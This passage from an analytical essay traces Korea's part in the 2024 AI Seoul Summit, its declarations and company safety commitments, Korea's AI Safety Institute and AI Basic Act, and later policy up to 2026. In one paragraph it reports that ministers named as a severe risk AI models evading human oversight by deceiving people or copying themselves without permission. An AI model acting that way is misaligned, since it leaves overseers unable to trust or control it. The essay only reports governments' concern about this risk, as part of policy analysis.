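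In a passage that foreshadowed what later happened to the summit's agenda, Britain and Korea listed "advancing AI safety" among the subjects they intended to keep discussing, alongside the digital divide, digital literacy and online government services. The list is much closer to Korea's Digital Bill of Rights than to the programme at Bletchley Park. By signing the document, Sunak accepted that his government's talks with Korea would treat AI safety as one digital issue among several.

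Lee was also in London to sign science and technology agreements with Donelan and the Korean industry minister, Bang Moon-kyu, at the Royal Society. According to the UK government's *Landmark sci-tech deal with the Republic of Korea*, a press release of 21 November, these included a commitment to speed up cooperation on safe and responsible AI, building on Korea's plans to co-host "the next AI Safety Summit" with Britain. Unlike the semiconductor framework and the space memorandum, the AI commitment has no title, and it is probably the paragraph in the Accord. The release also announced up to £4.5 million for partnerships between British and Korean researchers, but no money for the summit.

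That release omits the words "mini" and "virtual," although the two leaders kept both in the Accord. A month later, Hong Jin-bae, a senior MSIT official, also left them out when he told an awards ceremony in Seoul that the ministry planned to hold an AI Safety Summit in May, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Summit to be Held in May Next Year* (2023). He may only have been abbreviating, but both governments were getting used to speaking of the event as a summit in its own right.

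### The April 2024 announcement

The UK government published the promised details in April, in *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). The meeting, now called the AI Seoul Summit, would take place on 21 and 22 May, about three weeks past the original six-month timeframe. Sunak and Yoon would co-chair an online session for leaders on the first day, and Donelan and Lee would host digital ministers in person in Seoul on the second.

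So the event was no longer entirely virtual, though Coulter still described it as largely virtual in the Reuters report *South Korea to host second AI Safety Summit on May 21-22*. Its purpose had changed too. Some of the interim review remained, since the hosts would ask selected companies how they were keeping the safety commitments they had made at Bletchley Park, and the first version of Bengio's report would come out alongside the meeting. But the British government no longer described the event as preparation for France's summit, which it now expected "over the next 12 months".

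The agenda had expanded beyond safety to include innovation and inclusivity. In *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government presented all three as the priorities on which it hoped countries and companies would converge. Innovation meant using AI to advance fields such as healthcare and drug discovery, and inclusivity meant sharing its benefits equally. Lee said he was pleased that Korea "takes the baton from the UK", and hoped for closer cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion".

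The published record does not establish whether the two additions came from Korea. They matched Korean concerns, since Lee had wanted safety measures that did not hinder development and Yoon had warned of the digital divide. But the British government called innovation "a particular focus" of its own approach in the same announcement, and participants at Bletchley Park had already discussed how to spread the benefits of AI more widely.

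Critics argued that the wider agenda would dilute the focus on the safety of the most advanced models, which had set Bletchley Park apart from many other international meetings on AI. CSIS thought the criticism had some merit, and recalled that as late as the end of April sceptics had expected a diminished and largely irrelevant successor. Velasco and colleagues are more favourable, and cite Seoul as a precedent for discussing the opportunities of advanced AI together with its risks. They think this approach can attract more participants without losing the focus on the most capable systems. Whether it can depends on how much time ministers spend on the risks, and a two-day meeting with three themes leaves less time for each. The broader programme had a clear advantage for Korea, because its government had far more to say about innovation and inclusion than about loss of control.

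## What came of the agreement and of Korea's proposals

Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, about three weeks after the six-month deadline they had set at Bletchley Park. They had promised an online summit, but only the first day was online. Yoon and Sunak co-chaired a leaders' session by video that day, and Lee and Donelan co-chaired a ministers' session in person the next day at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. Asia Economy's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* reported that 19 countries attended the ministers' session, along with companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom.

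### How much of the interim review survived

Part of the meeting was still the interim review that MSIT had described. According to the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the hosts asked a limited number of participants to tell the leaders how they were keeping their Bletchley Park commitments and supporting innovation and inclusivity.

Pre-release testing was the easiest of those commitments to check, and companies were falling short on it. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to open their models to such testing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a late-April Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's safety institute access. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough given these problems, and the department replied that the agreements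 reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". The leaders did not mention the shortfall in anything they signed.

The ministers' first session was on safety, with presentations from national safety institutes and a discussion of the interim version of Bengio's report. The second, on "sustainability and resilience", covered AI's energy use, its effects on jobs, misinformation and bias. Britain had left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums in 2023, but six months later they took up much of this session. Yoon had good reason to be pleased, since he had made disinformation one of his main warnings at Bletchley Park.

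### What the governments signed

On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration, in which they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. The full text is in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Korea's presidential office considered the declaration an advance on Bletchley Park because heads of state had made it rather than ministers, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. But it had eleven parties, compared with the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the same eleven had joined the testing agreement the previous November.

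In an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, the same leaders agreed to link their safety institutes. The institutes would, "as appropriate", share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and create tests together. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presented this as a commitment to launch a network, although the leaders had written only of a "shared ambition" to develop one. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Korea, and still exists under a longer name.

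The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May is the most substantial of the three texts. In it, 27 countries and the EU said AI models could pose "severe risks" if they were able to meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

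At Bletchley Park, governments spoke of catastrophic harm without saying which capabilities would let a model cause it. The Seoul text is more precise, though it leaves the threshold to be determined later. Korea also went on record about loss of control, since Lee co-chaired the session at which ministers named it as a severe risk.

China did not sign the ministers' agreement. Its representatives attended the ministers' session and joined the discussion on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China is not among the 27 signatories listed there. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that China was not part of the agreement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, however, wrote that Chinese representatives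 had signed ministerial and business statements. The official list should settle the question for the ministerial statement. The foundation may have been thinking of Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer that signed the companies' safety commitments.

CSIS pointed out that the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session, following Britain's practice of the year before. China had endorsed the main text at Bletchley Park, but none of the sources explains why it did not endorse this one. Without its endorsement, the governments' most specific language on dangerous capabilities was not even politically binding on the country with the strongest AI industry after the United States.

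### The companies' commitments

Sixteen companies, including Naver and Samsung Electronics, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. The Bletchley Park testing agreement had listed no Korean companies among its developers.

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than anything companies had accepted in November. Each company undertook to:

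- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from its home government as appropriate;
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do so;
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the French summit.

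However, the companies would set the thresholds themselves, and no one could penalise them for breaking their commitments. Two critics made this point in a Reuters report carried by Fox News (2024). Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted governments to make the rules on behalf of the people affected. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, wanted companies to prove that their services met compulsory safety standards before selling them.

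The commitments seem to have changed what companies published. METR, which evaluates AI models, keeps a tally in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, ten of the original sixteen companies had published a safety framework, some for the first time, and so had two of the four that joined later. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had still not published one, some ten months after the deadline. IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

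Of the two Korean companies' frameworks, METR counts Naver's among the twelve but not Samsung's, which covers AI that runs on the customer's own device. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and models small enough to run on a phone are rarely at the frontier. Samsung may therefore have had little to assess, but then it is unclear what it gained from signing beyond being listed as a signatory.

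### Whether the wider agenda diluted safety

CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that the wider agenda diluted the focus on safety, and it conceded that the Seoul summit drew fewer attendees and less news coverage than Bletchley Park. But it argued that a smaller turnout was to be expected of a "mini summit" and that the meeting had still produced something substantive. Japan, Korea and Canada had announced safety institutes, and the hosts had persuaded ten countries and the EU to have such institutes cooperate. CSIS credited Bletchley Park with establishing the idea of a safety institute and Seoul with bringing it to international scale.

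The ministers' text supports CSIS's view. Six of its numbered paragraphs cover safety, four cover innovation and three cover inclusivity. The safety paragraphs have specific content, while the others are mostly general statements about digital literacy, access to computing and sharing benefits. So the wider agenda took up ministers' time, but it does not seem to have weakened what they agreed about dangerous models.

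The critics have a better case in light of what followed. French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at their meeting, which they renamed the AI Action Summit. Governments had accepted safety as one of three themes in Seoul, so they could hardly object to its being one of five in Paris. France held the summit there on 10 and 11 February 2025. Korea and France thus hosted in the order announced at Bletchley Park, but the French summit came fifteen months after Bletchley Park instead of twelve.

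### Low-power chips

The ministerial statement included Lee's proposal for more efficient AI chips, which he had pressed on other delegations in 2023. In the section on innovation, the ministers encouraged companies to develop and use resource-efficient AI, for example by "applying low-power AI chips" and running environmentally friendly data centres. MSIT told Yonhap that the statement included South Korea's vision for such chips, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024).

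This is the clearest case of a Korean idea from Bletchley Park ending up in an agreed text, but it is a very small one. The chips appear only as an example in a sentence encouraging companies, and governments took on no task themselves. Lee said only that Korea would share successful cases.

### The AI safety institute

The proposal for a safety institute had a more practical result. In November 2023 Lee had promised only to study the idea. Yoon first announced the institute publicly in his opening remarks in Seoul, saying it would serve as "a node of the global network". The next day Lee said it would be located at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024).

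The Korea AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, just over a year after Lee's promise. Lee had left office as minister that August. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) described the institute as a follow-up to the Seoul summit. The institute's recruitment page, *AISI Career*, lists its tasks as leading on AI safety policy, carrying out experiments and analysis, and researching new risks as the technology develops.

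The first director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters at the opening that the institute would be a collaborative institution, not a regulator, and would make sure Korean AI companies met no obstacles abroad. This is very close to Lee's 2023 argument that safety should help companies export. Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* listed loss of control among the risks, but the evaluations Kim promised for the following year concerned deepfakes, for which Korea already had a budget.

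The institute started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, when its British counterpart had around 130. The gap remained in September 2026, when only six of its staff were doing technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) ("AI safety evaluation staff: 200 in Britain, 34 in the US, a mere six in Korea"). The six are evaluators only, so the figure is not comparable with the planned total of 30. The institute also had far less money and computing power than those in Britain, the United States and Japan. Six people cannot test every important American and Chinese model that Koreans use, so Korea presumably still relies on what foreign institutes and developers choose to share, as it did when it joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park.

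Kim has been asking for something broader, a response system that ordinary people would notice. In an interview shortly before the institute's second anniversary, he argued that a state telling its citizens it is moving to an AI society must give them somewhere to take the new problems this causes (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* ["AI's risks are only beginning, and even people who do not use it will become victims"]). Running such a system is a different job from testing frontier models and would need its own staff.

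### From light regulation to the AI Basic Act

At Bletchley Park, Lee wanted safety rules only to the extent that they did not hinder development. By the end of the Seoul summit, he sounded a little more willing to legislate. In the Reuters interview that Fox News carried, he said that laws tended to lag behind AI, but that the public needed flexible rules to use it safely. He still sorted AI by use. In the remarks that Daum published, he said that language models could lead to medical devices, chatbots and deepfakes, and that it was crucial to tell good applications from bad.

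The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a year later than MSIT had first hoped and during a political crisis. Yoon had declared martial law on 3 December, and the Assembly had impeached him on 14 December. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026 under his successor, Lee Jae Myung.

The law combines the two approaches that had separated Korea from Britain in 2023. Companies have duties over "high-impact" AI, meaning systems used in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, where a mistake can seriously harm someone's life, safety or rights. They must also tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label its output, so part of the October 2023 watermark plan is now compulsory. Developers of very large models have a separate safety duty, which depends on the computing power used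 to train the model, not its purpose. The government set the threshold at 10^26 operations, which only the largest training runs reach. Above it, developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

Korea now has a binding rule aimed at something like frontier AI, which neither the Bletchley Declaration nor Korea's own 2023 policy contained. The penalties are very light. A developer that neglects the safety duty risks a fine only if it then ignores an official order to correct the problem, and the maximum is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. That is trivial for a company that can afford a training run large enough to fall under the rule, and the order itself matters much more than the fine.

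MSIT also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would fine anyone. That covers all of 2026, so the fines have not yet been able to deter anyone. Some of the pressure since then has been to regulate in ways that help companies. Yoon So-jin (2026), in *[이재명 정부 1년]③'AI 3대 강국' 가시권 진입 성과...지속 가능한 생태계 구축은 과제* ("One year of the Lee Jae Myung government: a top-three AI power comes into view"), a review of the new government's first year, quotes expert advice to adjust regulation industry by industry to support Korean AI companies. Lee Jong-ho would probably have been comfortable with most of this, because the law exists but the government has been careful not to let it slow companies down.

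### The proposal for a UN organisation

Korea made the least progress on the proposal it had promoted longest, a UN organisation for AI. On the second day of the Seoul summit, the foreign ministry held the AI Global Forum that Yoon had promised in support of the proposal, with mostly the same participants as the summit. But the result news agencies reported was a pledge by 14 companies, six of them Korean, to develop AI responsibly, use methods such as watermarking and help vulnerable groups. In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders undertook to engage with existing work at the UN, the G7, the G20, the OECD and elsewhere, but they did not propose a new organisation, even though Korea co-hosted the summit.

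In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess the evidence on the technology's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss AI. Both stem from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. Neither can set rules for digital ethics, as the organisation Yoon proposed in Paris in 2023 would have done. The panel is more like Bengio's report, because its findings do not tell governments what to do.

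There is no good evidence that Korea's campaign brought about either of them. Many governments wanted the UN to do more on AI, and the UN's own advisory body was at work before Yoon spoke at Bletchley Park. But Korea has continued to raise AI at the UN. Lee Jae Myung chaired a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025 and called for a principle of "responsible use", according to Asia Economy's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*.

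### Lee Jae Myung's declaration of 2026

Lee Jae Myung set out his own AI policy in San Francisco on 24 July 2026, before an audience that included the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In his *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he promises that Korea will be an irreplaceable part of the AI supply chain, put AI to use faster than any other country, help expand the AI market worldwide, and make AI responsible and human-centred.

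The text includes only one of the four positions from Bletchley Park, regulation. Lee Jae Myung cites the AI Basic Act, which the English version calls the Framework Act, and hopes to share with other countries Korea's efforts to put "safe, trustworthy AI systems" into practical use. The English version describes Korea as "enacting" the law in January. *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약"* ("President Lee in 'San Francisco AI declaration': Korea to become an irreplaceable core of the AI supply chain") (Song, 2026) correctly reports that he said in Korean that the Act took effect then.

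He does not mention the safety institute, low-power chips or a new UN organisation. He talks about chips throughout the speech, but as a product that Korea will supply in enormous quantities, backed by an investment plan of about 4,700 trillion won (roughly $3 trillion). He wants a stable energy supply, whereas Lee Jong-ho wanted chips that used less energy. He also says that Korea is working with existing international organisations on a "Global AI Hub".

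The omissions may not mean much, because this was a speech to investors and the institute remains open whether or not the president talks about it. The proposal for a UN organisation, however, existed only in speeches, so a president who stops making it has in effect dropped it. The concern that has lasted best is that AI's benefits might reach only some people. Yoon raised it at Bletchley Park, though Britain had hardly considered it a frontier risk. Lee Jae Myung promises an "AI Universal Basic Society" in which nobody is left behind, and gives it far more space than safety.
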